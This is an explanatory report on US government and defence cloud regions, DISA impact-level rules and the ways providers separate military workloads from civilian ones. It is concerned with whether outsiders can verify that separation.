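# Government cloud regions and the difficulty of verifying that military and civilian computing are separate

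## What a government cloud region is and what "separate" can mean

A government cloud region is a group of data centres that a commercial cloud company runs as one unit for public bodies and their contractors, separate from the regions it rents to everyone else. The best-documented ones are American. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all sell computing to the US Defense Department (called the Department of War in recent documents) as well as to banks and shops. This raises the question of which of a provider's machines do military work, and who can tell.

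Providers usually say that government work is separate. That may well be true, but "separate" can refer to the building, the machine, the network and its administration, the staff, or the pool of capacity, and a customer can easily have some of these kinds of separation without the others.

### The parts of a cloud

A data centre is a building that houses servers, along with their power supply, cooling and network links. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centres into availability zones. AWS (2024), in a white paper on how it contains failures, defines a zone as one or more data centres with their own power and connections. Zones in the same region are up to about 100 km apart, so that a flood or power cut should disable only one of them. A cloud region is a set of such zones in one area, with its own service endpoints, the network addresses to which customers'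 programs send requests. A dedicated region is one that the provider reserves for a defined class of customers, such as one government or one defence ministry.

Most customers rent part of a server rather than a whole one. Software called a hypervisor divides a physical server into several virtual machines that each behave like a computer of their own. Two virtual machines on the same server may belong to different tenants, meaning customers whose work runs on infrastructure that other customers may also use. When a tenant orders a virtual machine, AWS's software finds a physical server with spare capacity, attaches storage and a network connection, and issues credentials. The tenant normally doesn't choose the server or learn which one it is.

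The provider's staff run, update and monitor the cloud through a set of systems and accounts called the management plane. It matters for judging whether two regions are separate, because a single management plane can reach both even if they share no machines.

### The American product families

The Defense Department grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, using impact levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. Level 6 covers data classified as Secret. Cloud providers' product lines roughly follow these levels.

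- AWS GovCloud admits federal, state and local agencies, but also contractors, educational institutions and other US customers with sensitive work, as AWS explains in its answers to common questions. AWS Secret and AWS Top Secret take classified work from government agencies. In June 2026 AWS opened a Secret cloud to industry as well, as Konkel (2026) reported in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*.
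- Azure Government, Microsoft's family, has three "US Gov" regions for federal, state, local and tribal bodies and their partners. Two more, US DoD Central and US DoD East, admit the Defense Department alone, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) in Azure Government*. Azure Government Secret takes agencies and partners that work with Secret data.
- Google Distributed Cloud, in its air-gapped form, serves defence and intelligence agencies with Secret and Top Secret work. An air gap is the absence of any network connection to the internet or other outside networks. For less sensitive military work Google uses its ordinary US regions, with a set of software controls called Assured Workloads.
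- Oracle sorts its regions into "realms", which Oracle describes as physically separate from one another. It has a US Government Cloud, a US Defense Cloud, and air-gapped National Security Regions for classified defence and intelligence work.

### How the military came to rent from four companies

Amazon calls itself the first government cloud provider, and for infrastructure that seems right. eWeek reported that Microsoft launched a dedicated government version of its online office software in February 2010, but that was a finished application, not a region where agencies could run their own. Amazon opened the first GovCloud region on 16 August 2011 because US export rules on defence data limited access to "U.S. persons". AWS (2011) explained that, before GovCloud, agencies holding such data could not put it in the cloud. Amazon's technology chief wrote in *Expanding the Cloud* (2011), on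 the blog All Things Distributed, that he did not expect GovCloud to serve only the US government and its contractors.

In 2013 AWS signed a ten-year, $600 million contract to serve the CIA and its sister agencies, according to HotHardware's *Amazon Web Services Announces 'Secret Region' Cloud Service For The CIA*. AWS launched an air-gapped Top Secret region in 2014 and a Secret region in 2017 (AWS, *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025*). The Secret region came out of the CIA contract, but any agency with Secret-level access and its own contract could use it (SiliconANGLE, 2017).

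The Defense Department first tried to buy cloud services from one company. It awarded a contract called JEDI to Microsoft in 2019, Amazon and Oracle challenged the award, and the department eventually cancelled the contract, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon awards $9bn cloud contract to Google, Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft* (2022). The department replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which manages the department's cloud buying, says the new contract went to AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle on 7 December 2022. It has a ceiling of $9 billion and runs to June 2028, according to Federal News Network's *DoD ends cloud contracting saga with four awards*.

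A single military service can buy from all four companies, as the Navy's cloud office did in June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders*). Anyone adding up the Navy's computing would therefore need four sets of records. DISA has since asked for offers on a successor to JWCC with a ten-year ordering period and a ceiling of $21.6 billion (Edwards, 2026, *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*). Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle*, reported that DISA hopes to add providers to the present four.

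### Five things a provider can separate

Physical separation between two groups of customers might mean separate sites, separate rooms on one site, or separate racks in one room. AWS calls GovCloud "physically isolated" and Oracle calls its realms "physically separate", but it is unclear from either phrase alone which of these is meant. The difference matters for Google's air-gapped product, which can run at a forward military location or inside Google's own data centres, according to Palmer (2025), in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance*. In Google's data centres, the product's servers and network may be entirely separate from the public cloud but share its building and power supply.

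Separate machines, or physical separation in the narrow sense, means that the two groups share no servers. Logical separation uses software, encryption and access rules to keep tenants apart on machines they may share, and it depends heavily on the hypervisor. Oracle, which sells a product meant to address this risk, says that in older designs an attacker who breaks out of a virtual machine and takes over the hypervisor also controls the network, because the hypervisor manages both the virtual machines and the network. Oracle therefore moved the network functions onto a separate card that the server's own software cannot alter.

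Separation can also apply to the network and its administration. GovCloud has its own login system, which does not accept standard AWS credentials, and GovCloud credentials work only there. Its control planes (AWS's term for the software that carries out orders such as "start a virtual machine") are also independent, according to AWS's *Global services*. But every GovCloud account is linked to a standard commercial AWS account for billing, and customers can view their GovCloud activity and usage reports only through that commercial account, according to AWS's user guide. So the commercial side holds a record of how much a government customer uses, even though the customer's data stays in GovCloud.

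Separation can also apply to staff. Only vetted US citizens administer GovCloud, and operators in Oracle's National Security Regions hold Top Secret clearances. The rules for administrators don't necessarily apply to support staff. According to AWS's published answers, support cases may by default go to engineers outside the United States, with US-based engineers stepping in when a case needs access to restricted resources. In a post for GovCloud's fifteenth anniversary, AWS (2026) advertises round-the-clock support by US citizens. Either the older answers are out of date or customers have to ask for citizen-only support.

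The last one, capacity, is whether the provider can take machines that serve one group and give them to the other, and how quickly. It gets the least attention and is probably the hardest to see. Across an air gap, this means moving or rewiring hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips* (2026), which relays a report in The Information, Google and the Pentagon have discussed adding racks of AI processors to Google's classified environments, and those racks would have to be physically brought in. In a shared pool, no hardware has to move. *Software-Defined community cloud* (Johnson and Callaway, 2021) explains that a customer's "project" on Google's cloud can draw virtual machines and storage from any region or zone, and that Assured Workloads then restricts the choice by rule, for instance to the United States. A hall in such a pool could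 switch from mostly civilian use in the morning to heavily military use by evening without looking any different.

### One Navy system, seen from two neighbours

The US Navy runs its parts and logistics system on GovCloud, where it serves 72,000 users in six commands and tracks roughly $70 billion of goods, according to AWS's anniversary post. The West Virginia State Police also uses GovCloud, to run a national database for investigating crimes against children. The Navy therefore shares GovCloud with a police force, but not with a bank that uses an ordinary AWS region.

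| What may be separate | Navy and a bank in an ordinary AWS region | Navy and the state police in GovCloud |
|---|---|---|
| Building | "Physically isolated"; own rooms or own buildings not specified | Possibly the same |
| Machine | Different | Possibly the same, unless the Navy reserves its own |
| Network and administration | Different, except for billing and usage reports | Same management plane, different accounts |
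| Staff | GovCloud requires vetted US citizens with separate access rights | Same rules |
| Capacity | Fixed unless AWS moves or rewires hardware | One pool, apart from anything a customer reserves |

So the Navy's system is separate from the bank's in nearly every sense, but from the police's in hardly any. A claim that a system is separate therefore means little unless we know which other systems it is separate from.

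In Microsoft's Defense-only regions, the Navy would not share machines with the police. But the two Defense regions use the same isolated network and the same identity model as the three mixed government regions. In a version of its documentation from about 2024, Microsoft recommends the mixed regions for new military work and encourages customers to move existing work out of the Defense-only ones. The mixed regions had 150 services approved for impact level 5, while the Defense-only regions, the clearest separation on offer, had 60. It would not be surprising if many defence customers followed Microsoft's advice.

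### Safe from other tenants, or visible to outsiders?

Everything so far bears on two questions that are easy to confuse. The security question is whether the customer's data is safe from other tenants. The observability question is whether an outside observer, meaning anyone without the provider's or the military's internal records, can tell which computing is military.

The Defense Department can pursue the first. DISA reviews a provider's documents and, if satisfied, issues a provisional authorization, which is the department's approval of a service at a given impact level. Outsiders see hardly any of this. According to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, Google is not allowed to share the file behind its authorization, and anyone else who wants it must get it from DISA.

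Google's approach to level 5 work shows how a good answer to the security question can make separation harder to verify. Assured Workloads does not depend on infrastructure separate from Google's public data centres, and Google lists ten of its ordinary US regions as places where the work may run. Google protects the work with encryption, logical segmentation, a rule that data stays in the United States, and a requirement that support staff be vetted and located there. Johnson and Callaway argue that this is safer than relying on the perimeter of a special site, because engineers who trust the perimeter neglect the controls inside it. They also argue that it gets new hardware to customers sooner. These are Google's arguments for its own product, but DISA approved the design. Google Cloud (2025) announced that GenAI.mil, the department's AI service for 3 million civilian and military personnel,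 launched on this authorized commercial cloud in December 2025 for unclassified work.

Even if the isolation works perfectly, an observer has no military building to photograph or military power line to measure, and the encryption shuts out the observer as well as the other tenants.

Dedicated regions are only somewhat better in this respect. An observer who found US DoD Central could fairly conclude that the computing inside serves the Defense Department, but finding it would be difficult. AWS places its GovCloud regions in the "Eastern and Northwestern parts" of the country, and Microsoft's *Azure Government for national security* gives only the distance between the three Azure Government Secret regions, over 500 miles.

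A region's label is also a poor guide to who uses it. GovCloud hosted the 2020 census website and ran trajectory calculations for the Artemis II flight around the Moon. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration announced a Secret-level cloud environment built with AWS (NNSA, 2026). The agency looks after nuclear weapons but belongs to the civilian Department of Energy, so its machines could be classified as either military or civilian. According to Edwards, the Defense Department's next cloud contract will be open to customers across the federal government, so spending under it may include civilian use.

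Published totals have the same weakness. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for US government customers, but it gave one figure for Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud together and did not state the military share. Digital Journal's *Amazon vows $1 bn for data center towns, decries 'myths'* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the company promised to publish annual figures on its data centres' energy and water use. Such figures can show how big the operation is, but not whose work the electricity powers.

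A defence ministry has good reason to pay for security but little reason to pay for observability, since a rival that can identify its machines can also target them. The resulting lack of observability makes it harder for states to agree on limits they can check. It can also harm civilians whose records and payments may be handled in the same building, as the 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf showed.

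## Deciding how much separation a military workload needs

Separation costs money and can leave a customer with fewer services, as Microsoft's Defense-only regions show. Military offices therefore don't isolate everything to the same degree. A US Defense Department office that wants to move work to a commercial cloud first grades its data, and the grade determines the minimum separation. The rules are in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (30 January 2025).

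### How an office grades its data

A military workload's impact level determines how much separation it needs. The level depends on how sensitive the information is and how much harm would follow if someone disclosed it, altered it or made it unavailable, not on how much computing the workload uses. A few pages of Secret text belong at level 6, while a simulation that fills thousands of chips could be at level 2 if its data and results are fit for publication.

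The organisation that owns the information decides whether it is controlled unclassified information, which is unclassified material that agencies must or may safeguard under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. An authorizing official, who formally accepts the risk on the customer's behalf, then chooses the level. The official can choose level 5 for controlled information that seems to need extra protection, so two offices with similar data could easily end up at different levels.

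The office then looks for a cloud service with a provisional authorization at that level. A defence procurement rule, *239.7602-1 General*, generally bars contracting officers from buying from a provider without one. There are two exceptions. The department's chief information officer can waive the requirement, and a private cloud in a government facility can get its authorization after the contract award if this happens before operational use. Finally, the authorizing official reviews the system the office runs on the service and gives it an authority to operate.

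DISA authorizes services, not providers or buildings, so a "level 5 data centre" is strictly a data centre in which a level 5 service runs. The authorization sets the highest level of work the service may handle, because a provider that passes at a high level automatically gets the lower ones. An outsider who knows that a service is authorized at level 5 therefore still doesn't know how much of the work on it is at that level, or whether any is.

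| Impact level | Data covered | Who may share the machines | Where the data may sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public data and some unclassified data of low sensitivity | Any customer the provider accepts | Under US jurisdiction, but copies of nonsensitive data may sit anywhere |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information and other mission data, including data that directly supports military operations | Federal, state, local and tribal bodies and their contractors; sometimes other companies | Under US jurisdiction, in any building |
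| 5 | Unclassified national security systems, and controlled information that needs more protection | Federal agencies, and contractors running systems for them | Under US jurisdiction, in any building |
| 6 | Information classified up to Secret | Federal agencies, and contractors running Secret systems for the department | Under US jurisdiction, in a facility approved for Secret or higher |

Levels 1 and 3 existed in an earlier scheme, and the department merged them into levels 2 and 4.

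At level 2 the department accepts any service that has passed at the Moderate or High standard of FedRAMP, a programme that assesses cloud services for the whole federal government. At level 4 the provider must also show strong logical separation, for two reasons. Another customer on the same server might break into the department's virtual machines. Police seizing another customer's data might also take defence data from the same disks, so the provider must be able to hand over that customer's data without the department's.

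Only providers under contract to a federal department can offer Level 6 services, because the site needs a facility clearance and a provider can't get one without a contract. Even so, DISA expects the infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial cloud. Someone in the room might not be able to tell from the servers alone whether they did Secret or civilian work.

The guide covers classifications only up to Secret. Top Secret work follows other Defense Department policies, and the intelligence agencies offer their own approved clouds for it. The table therefore omits what is probably the most sensitive military computing.

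### The line runs around the federal government

DISA requires workloads at levels 5 and 6 to be physically separated from tenants outside the federal government, including state and local governments. Logical separation is enough between the Defense Department and civilian federal agencies, so a single level 6 server could hold both Army plans and diplomatic cables. DISA's example of a "federal government community" cloud is one it shares with the Department of State.

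So "government region" does not mean "military region", even at Secret.

The levels also depend on how secret the data is rather than on its military importance. A town council's data may share a level 4 machine with data that directly supports a military operation. Secret diplomatic cables get level 6 isolation even if no one in the military reads them. Anyone who looked for military computing only on isolated machines would therefore miss some of the work closest to operations.

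The rules on buildings are looser still. DISA uses "infrastructure" to mean the servers, the storage, the network between them, and the provider's management systems. The space that houses this equipment is "not a factor in DOD's separation restrictions except at Impact Level 6". A level 5 server may therefore share a hall, a power supply and a building entrance with a bank's servers.

A military cloud can be very small. DISA treats some private military clouds in commercial data centres as "virtually on-premises", meaning they count as if they were on a base. The smallest enclosure it accepts for them is a locked cabinet with closed, non-removable sides.

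The level 5 rule is also less firm because the guide contradicts itself on physical separation. The list of level 5 requirements includes physical separation from non-federal tenants, but in the introduction to the same part, DISA states that levels 2, 4 and 5 need "logical separation, and not necessarily physical separation" from other unclassified clouds outside the department.

The list seems to be older text that DISA had not yet rewritten. It is nearly the same as in the 2022 edition, while the sentence in the introduction is new. According to a note under the list, the level 5 section is under review with the National Security Agency (NSA) to fit a newer policy on national security systems. The two passages would agree if the introduction referred only to clouds that serve other federal agencies, but this seems less likely because its wording has no such limit.

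### How the level 5 rule loosened

The early rule, in DISA's *DoD Cloud Computing SRG v1r1* (2015), required level 5 work to run on infrastructure dedicated to the Defense Department or the federal government. DISA warned customers not to rely on labels such as "government clouds". A cloud with even one state, local, industry or foreign government tenant counted as shared. A provider could still propose an alternative with equivalent security, which DISA would judge case by case.

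DISA's *DoD Cloud Computing SRG v1r3* (2017) kept the warning and called such a cloud "public". A public cloud could host level 4 workloads but not level 5, although the department might waive the restriction if the provider could demonstrate sufficient separation between tenants. AWS GovCloud, which had state and private customers, would have been a public cloud by this definition.

DISA's *DoD Cloud Computing SRG V1R4* (2022) then set out a standard way to run level 5 work inside a larger level 4 service:

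- The customer must select physical machines dedicated to its own system.
- The system's stored data must be in encrypted form.
- The customer must control the encryption keys, and the provider's staff may have little or no access to them.
- The NSA must assess the system that manages the keys.

The law firm Crowell & Moring highlighted this change in its summary of the release, *The Department of Defense Updates Security Requirements for Cloud Services*. The machines that do the computing must be dedicated. Storage could apparently stay on shared equipment because encryption protects the data. In the earlier example of the Navy and the West Virginia State Police, a Navy system at level 5 could have stayed in GovCloud under this procedure, but the Navy would have had to reserve servers for it.

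The physical boundary of a level 5 system had shrunk from a whole cloud to a set of reserved servers, and it could move whenever a customer reserved more servers or gave some back.

In 2024 DISA split the guide into one volume for providers and another for military customers. By January 2025 the level 5 section contained neither the warning about "government clouds" nor the 2022 procedure. Other passages had become looser. A private cloud could now consist of "physical and/or virtual" infrastructure, and a "virtually on-premises" cloud, which previously needed physical separation from everything else in the data centre, could have physical, logical or virtual separation. DISA also added advice on reducing the risk of sharing storage in a public cloud by isolating processes, encrypting data, splitting it into pieces and tightly managing access.

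DISA required more security controls over the same period, though it seems to have become less insistent on separate hardware. Levels 5 and 6 could previously start from either the Moderate or the High FedRAMP standard, but the 2025 guide requires High.

DISA's website, *DoD Cloud Computing Security*, attributes changes in the guide to lessons from authorizing and using cloud services. *DISA Releases Rev 5 Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, by the compliance firm InfusionPoints, links the 2024 edition to a revised federal catalogue of security controls. Cost probably mattered too. One stated aim of the 2025 guide is to help move defence systems into "lower-cost commodity IT services", and providers can offer a service more cheaply if they don't have to build a second set of machines for it.

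DISA promised to update the level 5 section in a quarterly release, and by 30 June 2026 the guide had reached its seventh release. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026) describes changes in that release to staff vetting and facility clearances, but none to the rules on who may share a machine. One of the releases in between may have settled which reading is correct, so anyone building a level 5 service should check the current wording before relying on either.

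### Keeping the data under American law

A provider must keep all data it stores or processes for the department in a facility under exclusive US legal jurisdiction. This usually means a facility in the 50 states, the District of Columbia or the outlying US territories. DISA explains that the requirement protects the data from seizure and improper use by foreign governments and other non-US persons.

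There are several exceptions:

- A US base abroad may qualify, depending on the agreement with the host country about the legal position of American forces there.
- An authorizing official may approve another location, in which case the contracting officer must notify the provider in writing.
- Content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to their readers, may hold nonsensitive defence data anywhere in the world. A request for sensitive data must go back to storage under US jurisdiction.

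The 2017 edition already let officials approve other locations. The passages on bases and content delivery networks appear in the 2022 edition but not in the 2017 one.

Even when a provider stores data in its US data centres, the customer has to check the provider's terms to make sure that no other country has legal jurisdiction over that data.

The rule narrows an outside observer's search for the department's cloud computing to one very large country and some bases. It also produces records that would narrow the search much further. Providers must give the customer's agency a list of every physical location where its data could be, and keep the list up to date. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2025) requires customers at levels 4 and 5 to register each cloud service, its provider and its connection method in a DISA database. Providers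 must also be able to isolate a single military customer's data when a contracting officer or a subpoena requires it.

A treaty inspector would therefore not need a new kind of record, but getting access to the existing ones would be the hard part. Even then, the list of locations shows only where data could be, not how much computing happens at each site.

### Four systems, graded

Suppose that an Army command wants to move four systems to commercial clouds.

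Everything on a public military website is fit for publication, so the site belongs at level 2. It may share a server with a commercial online shop, and copies of its pages may be stored in other countries. It needs at least the ordinary logical separation that any FedRAMP Moderate service provides between its customers.

**A maintenance database** records which vehicles have faults and which spare parts are missing. A single entry reveals little, but an enemy would like to know how many of the command's vehicles can move. If the command designates the records as controlled unclassified information, they need at least level 4, which requires strong logical separation but allows a state agency's virtual machine to run on the same server. The authorizing official could still choose level 5 if the database as a whole seems to reveal too much. A summary classified as Secret would have to go to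 level 6.

US law defines a **national security system** as one that serves purposes such as intelligence, weapons or the command and control of forces, but generally not routine payroll or logistics. An unclassified system that sends movement orders to units would probably qualify. The official cannot choose a level below 5 for an unclassified national security system. On the stricter reading of the guide, the system needs machines that no state, local or private customer uses for its own work. A federal agency such as the National Weather Service could share those machines with only logical separation, and the building could be open to any customer.

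**Secret targeting data** is level 6. It needs dedicated infrastructure in a facility approved for Secret or higher, and the processing, storage and management systems must form a closed environment. The command also needs DISA's approval to connect to SIPRNet, the department's network for Secret information. Other federal agencies may have Secret work on the same machines. If the targeting system stores Top Secret intelligence, the guide no longer applies.

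Only the targeting system needs a space approved for classified work. The other three could run in one commercial hall among civilian customers. Because the levels are minimums, the command might put all three into a level 5 service to avoid managing several services. Any estimate of sensitive military computing based on level 5 capacity would then be too high, because it would include the public website.

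### How some allies choose

Britain grades information more coarsely, as Official, Secret or Top Secret. "Official" covers most government work, including public web pages and material that the Americans would divide among levels 2, 4 and 5. This information can go into public clouds with suitable controls, so an observer can infer even less from the British label about who shares the machines. For work that needs more isolation, the Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract in September 2025 for Google's air-gapped cloud.

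Australia has more grades, with Protected between its Official levels and Secret. Its process resembles the two American steps, in that an independent assessor examines the provider and the customer then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In July 2024, the Australian government announced that AWS would build a dedicated cloud for Top Secret work, costing at least A$2 billion. Defence and the intelligence agencies would share it, so this cloud too would serve a community of government customers rather than the military alone.

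NATO ordered an air-gapped Google cloud in November 2025 for its analysis and training centre in Poland, and it approved AWS in September 2026. Unlike an order for an air-gapped cloud, an approval may not give NATO any machines of its own. The American location rule would also be awkward for NATO to copy, because it has 32 members and no single jurisdiction covering their territory. NATO would first have to decide whose law should protect the data.

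## Separating buildings and machines

DISA's guide sets a minimum separation for each impact level but mostly lets the provider decide how to achieve it. A provider that wants to keep a defence customer apart from a bank has five main options, from most to least separate: a dedicated site, a dedicated building on a shared campus, a locked room or cage in a commercial hall, reserved servers in a shared region, and virtual machines on shared servers. Only the last option puts both customers on the same machine, so a provider could truthfully call any of the other four "physically separate".

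### Five ways to house a defence customer

| Option | Cost | Speed of growth | What civilians still share | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own site | Highest: land, power connection, cooling, guards, idle reserves | Months if there is room, years if not | Chip supply, probably spare parts | Construction, fences, power lines, cooling units, deliveries |
| Own building on a shared campus | High, but customers split the cost of land and power | Months to years | Also land and power feed, perhaps cooling | A building, though not necessarily whose |
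| Locked room or cage | Moderate: separate equipment, locks, cameras | Weeks to months | Also the building and its cooling | Nothing from the street; the enclosure from inside the hall |
| Reserved servers | The price of whole servers, busy or idle | Minutes to hours | Also racks, network and storage | Almost nothing |
| Virtual machines on shared servers | Lowest | Minutes | Also processors and memory | Nothing |

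The growth times are rough, and they assume that the provider can get the hardware.

Much of the extra cost of a separate site comes from idle equipment. A large shared region can draw on pooled spare capacity when a server breaks or demand rises, while a small military site needs its own reserve. Australia's dedicated Top Secret cloud, at A$2 billion or more, gives a rough idea of the total cost.

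Even the most isolated government site depends on the same chip supply as commercial sites. In 2020, for example, Oracle advertised its classified regions as identical to its commercial ones. If a provider buys the same server models for both, it can decide at the warehouse which region gets the next delivery. A military site could therefore take capacity from civilian customers without sharing a machine with them.

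### How a hypervisor keeps tenants apart

On a shared server, the hypervisor has to stop one tenant's virtual machine from reading or changing another's. Microsoft's *Azure guidance for secure isolation* explains how Azure does this.

A program in a virtual machine uses memory addresses that have meaning only inside that virtual machine. The processor translates each address twice, first through a table that the virtual machine controls and then through one that only the hypervisor controls. The hypervisor's table has no entry leading to another tenant's memory, so the program has no address that reaches it. When two virtual machines take turns on a processor, the hypervisor saves one machine's working state before loading the other's.

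In the basic design, a virtual machine uses disks and network cards by sending requests to a privileged operating system on the same server, which has direct access to the hardware and carries out the requests. For more speed, Azure can also connect a virtual machine directly to a device, and the hardware then limits which memory the device can access.

This separation relies heavily on a few pieces of software. Microsoft acknowledges that an attacker who took over the hypervisor, or the core of the privileged operating system, could compromise every other virtual machine on the server. It offers up to $250,000 for reports of critical flaws.

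AWS has tried to shrink that software. Its Nitro System, which underlies every type of virtual machine AWS has launched since the start of 2018, moves most of the hypervisor's work onto separate cards. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a server with a main board, where customers' programs run, and one or more Nitro Cards, which are small computers with their own processors and software. A card called the Nitro Controller receives the order to start a virtual machine and passes it to the hypervisor on the main board, which sets aside memory and processor time. The cards connect the new virtual machine to its disks and network, and they encrypt its data with keys that never leave the cards' memory in readable form.

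The remaining hypervisor has no network software, no general file system, and no command line where someone could log in. An attacker who broke into it would still have to get past the cards to reach the rest of the cloud.

AWS calls the cards "physically separate" from the main board. They separate the provider's machinery from the customers' programs, but they do not physically separate customers from each other, because two tenants on the same main board still share its memory and processor chips. The cards usually sit in the same metal case as the main board and use the same power supply.

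In June 2026 AWS released a hypervisor component for servers with its Graviton5 processor, and it has proved mathematically that the component keeps virtual machines isolated. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that every access to a virtual machine's memory has to go through this component. The proof shows that no unauthorized party can use the operations it covers to read or alter a virtual machine's private data. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of models and proofs, all checked by computer. The proofs cover the core operations that create, run and shut down a virtual machine, but not yet the management of attached devices, and they assume that the compiler and the hardware work correctly.

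### Is logical separation as good as physical?

AWS (2020) argued that logical separation can match physical separation and often does better. *Drivers for Physical Separation Requirements*, a chapter of the same white paper, calls it a "general misunderstanding" that physically separate environments give better protection. AWS points to the most common causes of unauthorized access, such as remote attacks, human error and insiders. The argument is reasonable, because a stolen password works just as well on a server in its own building, and a careless administrator can expose a whole site. AWS now keeps the paper for historical reference only, but Google makes a similar case for its software-defined approach to level 5.

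The argument is weaker for attacks that require two customers to share hardware. Cloud providers had long doubted that such attacks were practical outside the laboratory. *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) then showed that information could leak between tenants on a public Google service. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues (2026) obtained data from another virtual machine on a large commercial cloud without detailed knowledge of the victim. They blamed the practice of fixing hardware flaws one at a time without removing the underlying cause.

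The design of the cloud affected what the researchers could obtain. They rented whole servers at Google and AWS so that they would not harm other customers, CyberScoop reported. On AWS they obtained only non-sensitive data about the server itself. Google paid them a reward of more than $150,000. AWS had taken precautions against this kind of leak. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a design in which customers' virtual machines never share a processor's threads or innermost caches.

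Logical separation can be very good, but how good depends on the processor and the provider's choices, neither of which a customer can easily inspect. The new AWS proof doesn't entirely settle the question, because it assumes correct hardware and the leaks come from hardware. The remaining risk to a bank is probably small compared with the risk of stolen passwords, but a defence ministry has to worry about a foreign intelligence service with the patience and money to try the harder attack.

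AWS seems to concede some of this in its answer to the Defense Department. It described its method of meeting the department's physical separation requirement as "logical separation" through virtualization, encryption and "deploying compute to dedicated hardware", though the last of these physically separates machines.

### What a reserved host adds

A reserved host is a physical server that the provider rents to one customer. The customer can divide it into virtual machines, but no other customer's virtual machines run on it, which removes the risk of a leak to another tenant on the same server.

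Azure Dedicated Hosts reserve a physical server for one customer but change very little else. Microsoft describes them as the same servers it uses elsewhere, in the same data centres, on the same network and storage. When a customer orders one, Azure picks a server from all its capacity in the region or zone. If the server fails, Azure by default moves the customer's virtual machines to a healthy one and takes the failed one out of service. A customer who needs to stay on a particular machine can switch this off, but then has to arrange a replacement after a failure.

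Microsoft charges for the host even if the customer puts no virtual machines on it. The number of reserved servers is therefore an upper limit on how many the customer is using at any given moment.

Customers can also get a machine to themselves in other ways. Microsoft's *Virtual machine isolation in Azure* lists virtual machines so large that each occupies a server alone. Besides dedicated hosts, AWS sells "dedicated instances", which are virtual machines on hardware reserved for a single customer. According to AWS, the two differ physically little or not at all, and a dedicated host mainly lets the customer choose which server each virtual machine runs on. An inspector who asked only about dedicated hosts could therefore miss military servers that AWS rents out under another product name.

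A server can also be rented to one customer after another. A customer with direct control of a machine might tamper with its built-in software and leave the altered software for the next customer. AWS puts a security chip on the main board to prevent such changes, which makes it safer to rent the same server to the Navy one month and a police force the next.

The US Air Force used reserved hosts for the new ground control system of its GPS satellites. It used them to test software, not to fly the satellites. According to AWS, the programme needed more than 200 of these hosts to run more than 1,000 virtual machines, each with at least 8 virtual processors and 32 gigabytes of memory. AWS also reported that the head of the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists inside the Defense Department, expected automation to cut a three-week process to 15 minutes.

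All this ran in GovCloud, which received its level 5 authorization in September 2017 (AWS, 2017). State agencies and private companies used the same region. The Air Force did not need its own building to run a test system of this size at level 5.

### How the providers' designs compare

Microsoft separates level 5 systems by place in some regions and relies partly on settings in others. In US DoD Central and US DoD East, an office can start a level 5 system without extra settings because every customer is part of the Defense Department. According to Microsoft, some services in the wider government regions are ready for level 5 only after the customer turns on additional isolation for computing and storage. In a more recent version of its level 5 guidance, Microsoft still tells customers in the wider regions to review the isolation instructions.

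Someone checking a Defense-only region can examine the admission rule once. In a wider region, they would have to examine the settings of each military system, and do so again whenever the customer changed them. Mistakes are also more likely there, since an office that forgets a setting could put level 5 work on a server with a state agency's virtual machines. Microsoft advises customers to use the wider regions, which offer more services but are harder to check.

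Oracle separates defence customers from other government customers mainly by location. Its three regions in Ashburn, Chicago and Phoenix are for the Defense Department and customers who support the department's missions, while state and local governments are sent to other regions. Within a defence region, customers share servers unless they pay for their own. Oracle argues that its separate network card makes sharing safe and that strong isolation doesn't require a dedicated server.

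Separate regions can be close together. Oracle's 2020 data sheet listed nine government regions in four realms, for general government, defence, Secret and Top Secret work. All nine were in four places, and Ashburn seems to have had one from each realm. Oracle presumably chose such places partly with commercial customers in mind, since they are established data centre markets. An observer who learned that a defence region was "in Ashburn" would still have to work out which building it was in and whether other realms used the same building.

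Google offers a product near each end of the scale. Its air-gapped appliance is a self-contained unit for a single customer, and the military has sole custody of the hardware and data. Because the appliance has only one tenant, it meets the level 5 isolation rules without relying much on software to keep tenants apart. Google's software-defined community cloud, described earlier, instead keeps military work in ordinary US regions and separates it by rules and encryption.

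The appliance is not entirely separate from Google's civilian business either. According to Google Cloud, every unit ships unclassified, with unclassified drives and blank security keys, and the customer then labels it for controlled or Secret work. The customer must remove the drives and keys before returning a unit for maintenance, so the rest of the hardware is separate only while the customer has it. A count of the units Google ships would not show how many are used for Secret work.

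| Design | What separates defence from other customers | What a checker would need to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Azure's Defense-only regions | The region's admission rule | Who may open an account |
| Azure's wider government regions | Isolation settings for some services | Each level 5 system's settings |
| Oracle's defence regions | Separate regions in a separate realm | Admission rules, and whether buildings are shared |
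| Google's appliance | Military custody of the whole unit | Where each unit is and who holds it |
| Google's community cloud | Software rules and encryption | Google's controls and the customer's settings |

### When a cage counts as a military base

A cage in a commercial data centre is a compromise between a separate building and reserved servers. For the cage to count as "virtually on-premises", and so as part of a base, DISA sets several conditions:

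- The cloud must serve only the Defense Department, and no one else may use its equipment, monitoring systems or management plane.
- The department's own network must extend to the equipment, with military-standard protection where it meets other networks.
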